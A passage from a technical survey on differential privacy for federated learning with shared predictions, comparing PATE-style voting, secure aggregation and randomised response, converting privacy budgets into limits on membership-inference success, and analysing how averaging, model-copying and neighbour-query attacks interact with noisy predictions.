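3. The organisation adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and releases only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. A "student" model trains on the public inputs with these labels. Only the student leaves the organisation.

With $n_j(x)$ for the number of teachers that chose class $j$, the released label is

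$$\arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right) \right\}$$

Each record belongs to one teacher and can move at most one vote from one class to another, so each label adds at most $2\gamma$ to the privacy loss. In the experiments, γ was 0.05, so the noise scale was 20 votes and each label added at most 0.1. On MNIST, the student learned from 100 labels. Adding up the loss for each label gives an upper bound of 10, and a standard theorem for combining many releases reduces it to 5.80.

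Papernot and colleagues reduced the privacy budget further by calculating the privacy loss from the actual votes. If nearly all the teachers agree, the noise almost never changes the winning label and a change to one record cannot, so the label reveals very little. This calculation gave an ε of 2.04 on MNIST at 98.00% accuracy. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, it cut the budget from 26 to 8.19 at 90.66% accuracy. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) later switched to Gaussian noise and released a label only when the teachers largely agreed.

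The method needs many teachers. If 200 of 250 teachers vote "mole" and 50 vote "melanoma", melanoma wins about one time in 800 with a noise scale of 20. With the same noise and only ten teachers, melanoma wins about 38% of the time even if all ten vote "mole".

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a comparison in which PATE outperformed DP-SGD at the same privacy budget. According to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), PATE's advantage depends on splitting the data effectively. A federation can't choose how its data is split, and clients that hold different classes will disagree more often than PATE's teachers, which train on random samples of the same data.

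### Voting without a trusted server

In a federation, each client can naturally serve as a PATE teacher. If PATE were applied directly, the clients would send their votes to the server, which would add the noise. This would protect people from whoever receives the finished model, but the server would still receive every vote before adding the noise.

AE-DPFL, by Zhu and colleagues, removes the need for that trust. Each client writes its vote as a row of zeros with a 1 for its chosen class, and adds a small share of the noise to each entry. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result without seeing one another's inputs, then adds up the noisy votes and reveals only the winning class. The individual votes and the totals stay hidden.

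In one experiment, 200 clients labelled 500 public images, and the noise in the total had a standard deviation of 25 votes. Each client's share of the noise had a standard deviation of only about 1.8, which hides little by itself, so privacy depends heavily on the cryptography that keeps the server from seeing individual clients' votes. A rough calculation, using the δ of 0.001 that Zhu and colleagues used, gives a privacy budget of about 5.5 for a record that could change its client's vote on all 500 images, if the server learns only the result of the combined vote. The budget is about 230 if the server sees that client's noisy votes. If half the clients secretly gave the server their shares of the noise, the budget would rise from 5.5 to about 8, so the scheme tolerates a good deal of collusion.

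The table compares AE-DPFL with DP-FedAvg, in which clients share clipped and noisy weight updates. Here ε covers a client's whole dataset.

| Private data | Clients | FedAvg, no privacy | DP-FedAvg | AE-DPFL | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from several sources | 200 | 87.6% | 76.3% | 83.8% | 3.6–3.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 300 | 84.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 4.0 |
| MNIST, six digits per client | 100 | 97.8% | 84.2% | 95.1% | 4.3 |

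Assigning a smaller privacy loss to votes with strong majorities, as PATE does, lowered ε from 3.6 to 2.7 on the first dataset. It made no difference on the last, where each client had seen only six of the ten digits and the votes were more divided.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that with few clients, no method can hide a client's whole dataset at a reasonable privacy budget and stay accurate. For small groups, such as five hospitals, they propose kNN-DPFL, which protects single records. Each client uses a public feature extractor to find the private records nearest to a public image, and votes with their labels. The client trains no private model, and each record is only one of many neighbours. With ResNet-50 features, kNN-DPFL reached 86.3% accuracy at an ε of 2.8, on a task where training with noisy gradients reached 25.8%. With five clients and a harder set of images, it reached between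 55.5% and 61.2% at an ε between 4 and 5, compared with 72.8% to 82.0% for FedAvg without privacy. The paper describes each client sending the average of its neighbours' labels, but with so few clients the stated noise would overwhelm those averages, so the experiments probably used raw counts.

### What secure aggregation changes

Secure aggregation, the simpler form of this cryptography, lets the server recover only the sum of the clients' predictions. Most attacks on federated distillation, including Co-op LiRA, distillation-based LiRA and the label distribution attack, need the predictions of an individual client. The server would no longer have these, leaving it with roughly the same information as another client.

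Secure aggregation alone doesn't guarantee privacy, because the total can still leak information, most obviously when only two clients take part. A server could also request predictions on the same input in two rounds, leave the target client out of one, and compare the totals, though the comparison would be rough because the client models change between rounds. Adding noise to the total limits both kinds of leak. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual uploads, which Cronus relies on to filter out poisoned ones.

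*Practical One-Shot Federated Learning for Cross-Silo Setting* (Li, He and Song, 2020) presents FedKT, a system that lets a federation choose how much to trust the server. Each client runs a small version of PATE on its own data. It trains several teachers, has them vote on the public inputs and trains student models on the results. It then sends the students to the server, which trains a final model on their votes. If the clients trust the server, only the server adds noise. Otherwise, each client adds noise to its own teachers' votes, so the students are already private when the server receives them. Because no record belongs to two clients, the clients' privacy budgets are not summed.

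With an ε of about 2.6, FedKT reached 76.8% accuracy on the Adult income data with server noise and 77.6% with client noise, compared with about 82% without noise. Always predicting the lower income bracket would be right about 76% of the time, so the noisy models did only slightly better than that. A larger privacy budget of 4.73 raised accuracy with server noise to 80.2%. Li and colleagues warn that these budgets depend on the private votes, so publishing the budgets could itself leak information.

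| Scheme | Where the noise goes | Who sees unprotected votes or models |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, FedAUXfdp | The client's own training or classifier | Nobody |
| FedAUX | The classifier for the scores | The server |
| PATE | The combined vote | The organisation that holds the data |
| AE-DPFL, kNN-DPFL | A share on each client's vote | Nobody, if the secure computation works |
| FedKT, server noise | The server's vote count | The server |
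| FedKT, client noise | The vote inside each client | Nobody |

*FL-PATE* (2021) combines training and voting. Groups of clients train each teacher by federated learning, with noise that hides each client's contribution, and the teachers then label public data for a student. The privacy loss does not grow with the number of inputs the teachers label. If the server adds the noise, as is common in this kind of training, clients have to trust it. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) includes a federated method that needs no real public data. The server generates synthetic inputs, and in one setting, Gaussian noise is added to the sum of the clients' outputs on them. Whoever computes the sum sees the individual outputs unless the clients use secure aggregation.

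### Clients that defend together

The cancelling of noise in a sum can also protect a few clients within a larger federation. Bai and colleagues developed this idea in *United We Defend*, for clients that share weights. Their system, CoFedMID, is for a coalition of clients that trust one another, such as hospitals under one administration, and it works in three ways:

- **Less exposure.** A coordinator, which is one of the members, tells each member which classes to train on in each round. The members' classes overlap as little as possible and together cover everything. On CIFAR-100, the number per member falls from 50 to 20 over the course of training.
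- **Selective reuse.** From the tenth round, each member brings back some of the records it left out, choosing those that improve its model most. A penalty discourages overconfidence on them.
- **Cancelling noise.** Members add noise to the last layers of their models before upload. The coordinator chooses the amounts so that their weighted sum is zero, which leaves the server's average unchanged.

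The table gives results on CIFAR-100 when five of ten clients defended themselves against seven attacks that follow records through successive rounds. The averages are calculated from the figures for each attack, and some of the published averages differ from them.

| Defence | Average area under the ROC curve | Area for the SeqMIA attack | Members found at 0.1% FPR, average | Change in accuracy |
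|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.89 | 7.0% | Accuracy of 46% |
| DP-SGD | 0.60 | 0.92 | 5.7% | −5 points |
| CoFedMID | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1.7% | −3 points |

When all ten clients used DP-SGD, accuracy fell by 16 points and SeqMIA still found 46.8% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. With CoFedMID, accuracy fell by 4 points and SeqMIA found 0.56%. This is a reason for caution about the DS-FL test, because noise too weak to give a meaningful guarantee may stop one attack and do nothing against another. However, SeqMIA has the advantage of seeing the clients' models, which a server in federated distillation doesn't.

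CoFedMID has no formal guarantee either, and its noise may be easy to remove. The coordinator appears to send each client in the coalition a single number per round, which the client adds to all the weights it perturbs. The server could probably estimate that number from the average of those weights, as it could estimate FedLP's shift from average logits. Bai and colleagues did not test this, but they did test an attacker that averages the coalition's models, which cancels the noise completely. With five clients in the coalition, SeqMIA's area under the curve was then 0.66, but it identified no training records at a 0.1% false positive rate. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on fewer records in each round, which clients that share predictions could also do.

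Those clients could also add the cancelling noise, with a fresh random number for every prediction. The server's plain average would stay exact, and large enough noise would make the individual predictions unreadable. But a coordinator that has all the numbers could expose every client's predictions by giving the numbers to the server. Secure aggregation protocols avoid this by having pairs of clients agree on cancelling numbers that no third party has.

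## What a privacy budget on predictions guarantees

Qi and colleagues gave each client a privacy budget (ε) of 5 per round for the labels it uploads. Zhu and colleagues reported 3.6 for a vote among 200 clients, and Hoech and colleagues reported 0.6 for a client's noisy classifier. The 0.6 budget covers only single records, while the other two cover everything a client holds, so the smallest budget is not necessarily the safest. Budgets are comparable only if they hide the same change in the data and cover the same releases. A given ε limits an attack's success in the same way in all three cases.

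### From ε to attack success

Suppose an attacker sees the output of a differentially private procedure and accuses whenever the output falls in some set $S$. The chance of an accusation is the true positive rate if the record was in the data and the false positive rate if it wasn't. Applied to $S$, the definition of differential privacy is already a limit on the attack:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

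*That which we call private* (2019) gives the limit in this form. Applying the definition to the outputs outside $S$, with the two datasets swapped, gives a second limit:

$$1-\mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + \delta$$

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that the two limits together are equivalent to differential privacy, so translating ε into error rates loses nothing. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, added the two inequalities and rearranged them:

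$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

Balanced accuracy is one half plus half of this difference. With a δ of 0, it is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

The last column of the table uses a limit from *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) that accounts for the share of candidates that are members. All the figures assume δ = 0.

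| ε | Members found at 1% FPR, at most | Members found at 0.1% FPR, at most | Balanced accuracy, at most | Correct accusations if 1% of candidates are members, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.6% |

A privacy budget of 1 looks weak by balanced accuracy but strong by the other measures. Because the measures can disagree in this way, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives a separate limit for each false positive rate and warns against relying on the average gap alone.

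Earlier limits on balanced accuracy were looser. Yeom and colleagues bounded the gap between the true and false positive rates by $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, which rules out nothing once ε exceeds 0.69. *That which we call private* improved this to $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ for a δ of 0, which limits balanced accuracy to 82% at an ε of 1, and Humphries and colleagues lowered that to 73%. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), some attacks reach the limit from Humphries and colleagues, so a tighter one has to use details of the method. Randomised response to a yes-or-no question allows an attacker to reach it, since with a budget of 1 it gives the true answer 73% of the time. With ten classes, randomised response with the same budget limits an attacker who sees one label to 57%.

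When δ is above 0, a single pair of ε and δ can make a method look much less private than it is. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) give an example of DP-SGD training in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. Its ε at a δ of 0.00001 would allow an attack to find up to 99.95% of members at a 10% false positive rate, but a full analysis of the same training lowers that limit to 61%. They recommend instead reporting a number called μ, for which the attacker's task is as hard as telling whether one random draw came from a Gaussian with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

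Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, tabulate the conversion from μ to ε. At δ = 0.00001, μ = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.4. Those ε and δ values alone would allow an attack to find up to 81% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but μ = 1 limits it to 9.2%. The difference matters for shared predictions because many noisy answers together behave almost exactly like one Gaussian draw.

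### When a client's records resemble one another

These limits apply to two datasets that differ in only one record. Humphries and colleagues point out that most membership experiments meet this condition by drawing members and non-members at random from one pool. Real members often have something in common. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than its neighbour's, or its staff may code diagnoses differently. A model trained there fits such patients better, so an attacker can guess membership from the resemblance. Limiting the influence of any one record doesn't prevent this, because the model learns the same pattern from the other records. In the extreme case, where all $n$ training records are identical, the factor in the limit rises from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{n\varepsilon}$.

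They tested this on networks trained with differential privacy, using standard attacks that did not exploit the resemblance. In one test, they sorted census records into two clusters, trained on one and took the non-members from the other. At an ε of 1 or more, the attacks were almost perfect. In another, a model trained only on women's records with an ε of 0.01 leaked about as much as a model trained on balanced data with no privacy protection. More natural divisions had smaller effects. Attacks improved clearly when the members were heart patients from one of four hospitals, but only modestly when the members came from one health region in Texas.

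Federated clients are in this position because each holds its own patients or customers. The guarantee still holds, but it means less than a reader might expect. An attacker would draw nearly the same conclusion about a patient if the hospital had left that patient's record out. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a simple remedy of multiplying the sensitivity by the number of related records. Protecting one person's twenty photographs this way is feasible, though it takes twenty times the noise. Protecting a whole hospital population this way is not feasible.

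If a client randomises everything it uploads, the problem doesn't arise among its own records. The guarantee then covers any two datasets the client might hold, so the limits in the table apply however similar its records are. It doesn't cover related records held by other clients, such as those of a patient's relatives.

### Which change the guarantee hides

Fu and colleagues separate guarantees that hide one record from guarantees that hide a whole client. Shared predictions allow a third kind, in which the budget covers only one prediction on one public input in one round.

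| What the budget protects | What the observer can't reliably tell apart | How clients get it | Does it hide the label mix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Two possible predictions on one input | Randomised response with a budget for each prediction | Not if the client sends many answers |
| One record | The client's data with and without that record | DP-SGD, or noise on a small final classifier | No |
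| A client's whole dataset, from the server | Any two datasets the client might hold | Randomised predictions that share one total budget | Yes |
| A client's whole dataset, in the combined result | The result with and without that client | Noise on a vote that secure computation adds up | Yes, if observers see only the result |

Randomising a client's predictions hides its whole dataset because the same change in a prediction can result from a small or a large change in the data. For example, a model's top class for a photograph could change from "mole" to "melanoma" because the client added one record or replaced all of them. The noise has to be large enough to hide either change, which is why this approach distorts the predictions so much.

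A record-level guarantee doesn't easily extend to a whole dataset. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains that a budget of ε for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records. Suppose a clinic has 2,500 records and a budget of 0.5 per record. Changing one diagnosis's share of the records by one percentage point changes 25 records, so the budget for that change is 12.5, which guarantees almost no protection. The server can therefore learn the clinic's label mix in some detail without breaking the record-level guarantee.

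A client could add less noise to its predictions if it scaled the noise to the influence of one record. If it could prove that one record never changes more than 50 of its 5,000 labels, the record-level budget would be 50 times the budget for each label instead of 5,000 times. Each label could then have 100 times the budget for the same record-level guarantee. But nobody has a useful proof of this kind for a deep network trained in the ordinary way, because a record that alters one training step also alters every step after it. Measuring the change on a client's own data, as Abourayya and colleagues did, isn't enough, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset.

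Simple models do have such a bound. In Hoech and colleagues' example with 2,500 records and ten classes, one record can move the final layer's weights by at most 0.25. For inputs with feature vectors of length one or less, this moves the confidence vector by at most 0.13, compared with 1.41 for an arbitrary change. However, a client with that bound does better to add noise to the layer once, as Hoech and colleagues did, because it can then answer any number of queries. DP-SGD gets its bound by clipping each record's gradient. The noise also flattens the model's confidence on individual records, as *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes, and so weakens the signal membership attacks use.

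Record-level budgets also limit attribute inference. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) bounds an attacker's success based on how well the attacker would do without the output. If an attacker who knows every other record would guess a missing field correctly 10% of the time, seeing the output raises this to at most 27% under a budget of 1. Yet Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which record-level privacy stopped membership inference but not attribute inference. The two findings are compatible if the attackers didn't know the other records, because they could then learn from the model how the field relates to the rest of a record, which the guarantee permits.

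### The cost of 100,000 answers

A FedMD client on Sun and Lyu's schedule answers 5,000 queries in each of 20 rounds. Suppose its total privacy budget for all 100,000 answers is 10. The budget has to cover the answers together because the server can combine them, as Wan and colleagues did with a client's logits from past rounds.

Under simple composition, budgets add up, so each answer gets 10 divided by 100,000, or 0.0001. Advanced composition gives a better figure in exchange for a small δ. Each answer points the attacker towards the truth or away from it, and over many answers these errors partly cancel. Kairouz and colleagues quote the usual formula for $k$ answers with a budget of $\varepsilon_0$ each:

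$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\varepsilon_0\left(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1\right) + \varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With a δ of 0.00001 and an $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.005, the first term is 2.5 and the second is 7.6, for a total of about 10. Each answer therefore gets about 50 times as much of the privacy budget as it would under simple composition.

Kairouz and colleagues also proved a limit on any such formula that does not take the randomiser into account. Here that limit is about 0.0063 per answer. A calculation specific to ten-class randomised response gives about 0.014, since most of its random labels carry no information about which of two classes is the true one. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) notes that constant factors like these can matter a great deal in practice. The last column of the table shows how many clients the server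 would need to match the accuracy that 1,000 clients reach with a budget of 1 per label.

| Method of adding up | Budget per answer | True label reported | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple composition | 0.0001 | 10.001% | 250 billion |
| Advanced composition | 0.005 | 10.05% | 100 million |
| Best possible for any randomiser | 0.0063 | 10.06% | 60 million |
| Calculated for this randomiser | 0.014 | 10.13% | 12 million |

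A client that picked labels at random would report the true label 10% of the time. In a round of 5,000 answers, that is about 500 true labels, give or take 21, and advanced composition allows about two more. Adding noise to confidence vectors does no better, since Gaussian noise under the same total privacy budget would need a standard deviation of about 220.

Even this gives little protection. A total ε of 10 at a δ of 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of 2, which allows an attack to find up to 37% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Distillation-based LiRA found 36% in DS-FL with no protection, so the guarantee wouldn't rule out the success rate that Shi and colleagues measured.

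### Ways to spend less

Sending fewer answers leaves a larger privacy budget for each one. PrivateKT needed only two public inputs per round. At that rate, a client sends 40 answers over 20 rounds. Simple composition then gives each answer a budget of 0.25, and about 32,000 clients would match the accuracy in the table.

A client that predicts on 5,000 inputs in a single round can give each answer a privacy budget of about 0.022 under advanced composition. This reduces the number of clients needed from 100 million to about 5 million, which is still far more than any group of hospitals could provide. If the client predicted on only two inputs in that round, each answer would get a budget of 5, and the client would report the true label 94% of the time.

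RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from users, randomises each person's value once, stores the result, and adds fresh randomness to the stored version for each report. However many reports a person sends about an unchanged value, the server can learn at most the stored version. A client in federated distillation could similarly store one randomised label per public input and resend it whenever that input returns. The server then couldn't average out the noise by querying the same suspected record in every round.

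The saving from reuse depends on how often the server repeats inputs. If the server draws 5,000 inputs from a public set of 50,000 in each of 20 rounds, a client sees about 44,000 different ones, so reuse avoids just over half of the 100,000 answers. The client also has to keep its first label for each input, even after its model improves. If it drew a new label whenever its prediction changed, the server could see the change, which the original budget wouldn't cover.

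When messages pass through a shuffler, the server sees only how many clients gave each label, so other clients' random labels help hide each client's own. Fu and colleagues estimate the privacy gain at roughly the square root of the number of clients, which is about 32 for 1,000 phones and 3 for ten hospitals.

In a large federation, shuffling saves more of the budget than reuse does. With 1,000 phones and a budget of 1 per label, simple composition allows ten answers at a total of 10. By a rough calculation, shuffling would allow about 8,000 at the same total with a δ of 0.00001, and about 140 at a total of 1. The same calculation supports Qi and colleagues' claim that one budget can cover PrivateKT's whole training, but only for a limited number of rounds. With two labels per round and a budget of 5, the claim would hold for about 50 rounds with 1,000 clients and about five with 100.

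The calculation assumes that clients send each answer separately. If a client sends all its answers in one bundle, the shuffler hides who sent the bundle, but the answers in it remain linked. If the shuffler's operator gave the server the senders' names, the 8,000 answers would have a total budget of 8,000 under simple composition. Cryptographic protocols can reduce how much clients have to trust the shuffler.

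Fu and colleagues also warn about a similar procedure that some systems use for weights, in which each client sends its parameters as separate anonymous messages and counts the privacy budget of only one, assuming the parameters are independent. This doesn't give the privacy gain from shuffling. For predictions, the assumption would clearly be false, since all of a client's predictions come from one model trained on the same records.

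### What a stated budget has to include

The budgets that researchers report for shared predictions hide different changes and cover different numbers of releases.

| System | Stated ε | Change it hides | Releases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivateKT | 5 | A client's whole dataset | One round, or more with shuffling |
| DP-FedCT | 0.1 | One record, if it alters at most 3,000 table entries | One upload |
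| AE-DPFL | 3.6 | A client's whole dataset | All 500 labels, if individual votes stay hidden |
| FedAUXfdp | 0.6 | One record | The whole run, which is a single round |

Sorting these systems by ε would put DP-FedCT first, although its figure has the weakest basis. A useful report would state which change in the data is protected, the number of answers and rounds, the total privacy loss after composition, and which parties clients have to trust. It would also give δ or, preferably, μ. Gomez and colleagues show that a method with an ε of 8 at a δ of one in a billion can be more private in every respect than one with an ε of 6 at a δ of 0.00001. Wan and colleagues' "budget" for FedLP measures the size of the perturbation and implies no limit on what an attacker can learn.

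With those details, researchers could run the missing comparison, measuring accuracy for the same clients, the same protected change in the data and the same total budget, once with randomised predictions and once with private training or a noisy vote. For protecting single records, private training has a clear advantage when clients answer many queries. For protecting whole datasets, the choice is between shuffled labels and securely counted votes, and both need hundreds of clients or more.

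*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes setting the noise level according to the attack success a client will accept. A hospital might decide that no attack should find more than 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. That requires a μ of 0.68, or an ε of about 2.8 at a δ of 0.00001.

Many published budgets are much larger than that. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) calls such guarantees "vacuous" against a worst-case membership attack, but acknowledges that the noise may still protect against the risks that matter in a particular deployment. In Shi and colleagues' DP-SGD test, for example, ε was 231, yet the attack performed close to guessing.

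## Whether perturbed predictions withstand attackers who adapt

In that test, Shi and colleagues ran only one membership attack, co-op LiRA. A server that knows its clients add noise could adapt by asking about the same record many times, fitting a model to thousands of noisy answers, or asking about similar inputs.

### Averaging repeated answers

Suppose a client uses randomised response with a privacy budget of 1 per answer. With ten classes, it reports the label its model predicts 23.2% of the time and each other label 8.5% of the time, so the server learns little from one report. If the same record appears among the public inputs in 20 rounds, and the client draws fresh randomness each time, the server can expect about 4.6 reports of the predicted label and 1.7 of each other label. By picking the most frequent label, the server would be right about 61% of the time. With 100 reports,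 it would be right about 96% of the time, as long as the model's own answer stays the same.

Researchers who study repeated surveys of the same users call this an averaging attack, for example in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022). The attack also works on noisy vectors, as in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023), where the attacker sums all the noisy reports and picks the entry with the largest total.

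For unusual records, the label can reveal membership. For example, if the client has wrongly labelled a photograph of a cat as "truck", a model that memorised the photograph predicts "truck", while a model that never saw it predicts "cat". If the server inferred membership whenever at least six of the 20 reports were "truck", it would identify 31% of such members and wrongly flag 0.5% of non-members. These rates are for the worst case, in which the label depends entirely on whether the client trained on the record.

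The attack doesn't break the privacy guarantee, because 20 answers with a budget of 1 each have a total budget of 20, which guarantees almost no privacy. If the client instead spread a total budget of 1 over the 20 answers, it would report the true label only 10.5% of the time. The server's best guess would be right about 11% of the time, against 10% for a blind guess. A client can therefore resist averaging by setting a small budget for all its answers together rather than for each one separately.

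Confidences take longer to recover than labels. Laplace noise with a budget of 1 has a standard deviation of 2.83, and averaging 20 reports reduces it only to 0.63. The server would need about 800 reports to reduce it to 0.1, roughly the level required to tell a confidence of 0.97 from one of 0.73.

Reusing a stored answer prevents an attacker from learning more by simply repeating a query, but *RAPPOR* (2014) cautions that this works fully only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. A client's model changes gradually, so its true answers in successive rounds are closely correlated.

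### Fitting a model to noisy answers

The server can average out the noise without repeating any input, because all of a client's answers in a round come from the same model. Suppose 500 public inputs show cats and the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every logit. Any single "cat" logit is off by about 3, but their average is off by only about 0.13. Training a network on the noisy predictions has a similar effect for every feature that many inputs share. The network settles near the average answer for similar inputs, unless it trains long enough to memorise the errors.

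The client's class mix is especially exposed because the label distribution attack works by averaging. If the client reports 5,000 randomised labels with a privacy budget of 1 each, the server can estimate the share of inputs that the model assigns to each class to within about 2.7 percentage points after one round and about 0.6 points after 20 rounds.

Ordinary federated training also relies on averaging out noise. If averaging the noisy predictions of ten clients gives a result accurate enough to learn from, a curious server can recover one client's predictions about as accurately by averaging them over ten rounds on the same inputs. With 1,000 clients, each can add much more noise, and the server would need about 1,000 rounds to average it out.

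Wan and colleagues used past rounds in AdaMSA, their attack that trains a copy of a client's model. For each public input, the server combines the client's logits from the current round $T$ and the $T_0$ rounds before it into one target:

$$\hat{p}^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\,p^t, \qquad Z = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t$$

Later rounds get more weight because the client's model has learned more by then. In round 10 with $T_0 = 3$, the weights for rounds 7 to 10 are 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29. If the client draws new noise in every round, combining the rounds this way halves the noise's standard deviation. The server then trains its copy to reproduce the combined logits.

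The experiments had ten clients and three settings:

- **Close-world:** the private data are EMNIST characters, and the public inputs are MNIST digits.
- **Open-world-CF:** the private data are SVHN house numbers, and the public inputs are CIFAR-10 photographs.
- **Open-world-TI:** the private data are again house numbers, and the public inputs are photographs from 20 classes of TinyImageNet.

Wan and colleagues used these public inputs only in the runs that test unrelated public data as a defence by itself. For the runs without a defence and those with noise, they took the public inputs from the same source as the private data. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the client's model, then that of the server's copy, on private test data.

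| Setting | No defence | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Public inputs from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-world | 83.43% / 83.79% | 74.68% / 74.79% | 75.65% / 75.53% | 82.97% / 82.68% |
| Open-world-CF | 71.11% / 71.25% | 65.89% / 65.61% | 65.22% / 67.64% | 53.57% / 53.78% |
| Open-world-TI | 71.11% / 72.13% | 65.76% / 65.02% | 65.09% / 68.41% | 51.14% / 53.54% |

In the close-world setting, Gaussian noise lowered the client's accuracy by almost nine points. It also made the stolen model less accurate, but that model still matched the client's. The result was similar when clients held uneven mixes of classes. With Gaussian noise and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the client reached 57.21% accuracy and the stolen model reached 56.88%.

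It is hard to say how much noise the attack withstood, because Wan and colleagues give a noise scale of 0.01 but no ε. That scale is tiny next to typical gaps between logits, so it is surprising that the client lost nine points. The past rounds also helped the attacker no more with noise than without it. In the close-world setting, they raised the copy's accuracy by 3.7 points without a defence and by 2.7 points under Gaussian noise. Most of the gain therefore probably came from combining successive versions of the model, which has a similar effect to combining several models.

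AdaMSA measures how well an attacker can copy a model's function, not whether the attacker can infer membership. A copy that classifies house numbers well may contain almost no trace of any one training image. For distillation-based LiRA, the server needs both good copies and the client's own prediction on the target record. Fitting a model to other predictions doesn't remove the noise from that prediction.

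In the earlier LiRA example, the client's scaled confidence on the patient's record was 2.48 standard deviations above what models that had never seen the record would give. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the scaled confidence shrinks that gap to 0.78 standard deviations. If the server can average 20 such predictions, the gap grows back to about 2.06. A strong attack on noisy predictions would therefore combine fitted copies with repeated queries.

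### Asking about neighbours of the record

A client could refuse to give predictions for records in its own training data. Shi and colleagues tested two ways around this with co-op LiRA, on CIFAR-10 with nearly even classes. In the first, the server trained a copy of the client's model on the client's other predictions and used the copy's confidence on the withheld record. This identified 4.53% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 1% for guessing. In the second, the server added random noise to the record and asked the client for predictions on the altered versions, which identified 4.23% of members.

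Co-op LiRA found between 20% and 22% of members when clients answered every query, so withholding removed about four fifths of the leak. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, either attack would correctly identify about 45 members and wrongly flag about 990 non-members. Shi and colleagues used a simple version of the neighbour attack and note that more advanced ones exist, so neighbours can probably reveal more than 4.23% of members.

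The refusals may reveal more than these attacks do. If a client refuses only for its own records, every refusal identifies a member. If it also refuses for a random 10% of other inputs, the server would see 1,000 refusals for members and 9,900 for non-members among the same 100,000 candidates, so about 9% of refusals would be for members. That is about twice the share of correct accusations in either attack. To avoid this, the client would have to refuse equally often for similar records that it doesn't hold.

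Slightly altered copies of an input also weaken the defence of storing one randomised answer per input. The client treats an altered photograph as a new input and draws a new random label for it. If the model gives all the copies the same label, the server could put 20 of them into one round and average the answers. A limit on the total privacy budget would still hold, and a very short list of public inputs, such as PrivateKT's two per round, would restrict how many copies the server could send.

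### Repeated questions to a noisy vote

In the closest published test of an adaptive attacker, *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) attacked PATE, CaPC, PromptPATE and Private-kNN. These systems add noise to a combined vote and release the winner.

An audit turns an attack's success into a lower limit on the true privacy loss, by running the definition of differential privacy in reverse:

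$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An attack that finds 5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate shows that ε is at least ln(50) ≈ 3.9. If the stated ε is smaller, the analysis or the code contains an error. Auditors use confidence limits for the two rates so that chance doesn't produce a false alarm.

Chadha and colleagues compared three attackers. The first tried to detect an ordinary training record and could send the same query repeatedly. The second could also plant a record designed to affect the vote as much as possible. The third could plant a record but saw only the answers to ordinary queries. Leakage was significantly lower when the attacker could not choose the queries, and higher in systems where a planted record could more easily affect many answers. A server that chooses the public inputs in federated distillation has the same control over queries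 as the first two attackers.

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) describes an attacker who sends PATE the same query many times and reconstructs the vote counts behind the noise. When the models were trained to predict income, the attacker could use their votes to infer a person's level of education, which was not in the query. PATE's differential privacy guarantee still held, because it protects people in the training data and not the person described in the query.

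Noise can also be designed for an attacker who adapts. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) consider a data holder that trains on a secret random selection from a pool, where each record has a 50% chance of inclusion. For each query, the holder calculates how much the answer would vary across the possible selections and adds noise to match, so stable answers need little. After each release, it updates its estimate of what an observer could know about the selection, because a second answer that reveals little by itself may reveal a lot when combined with the first.

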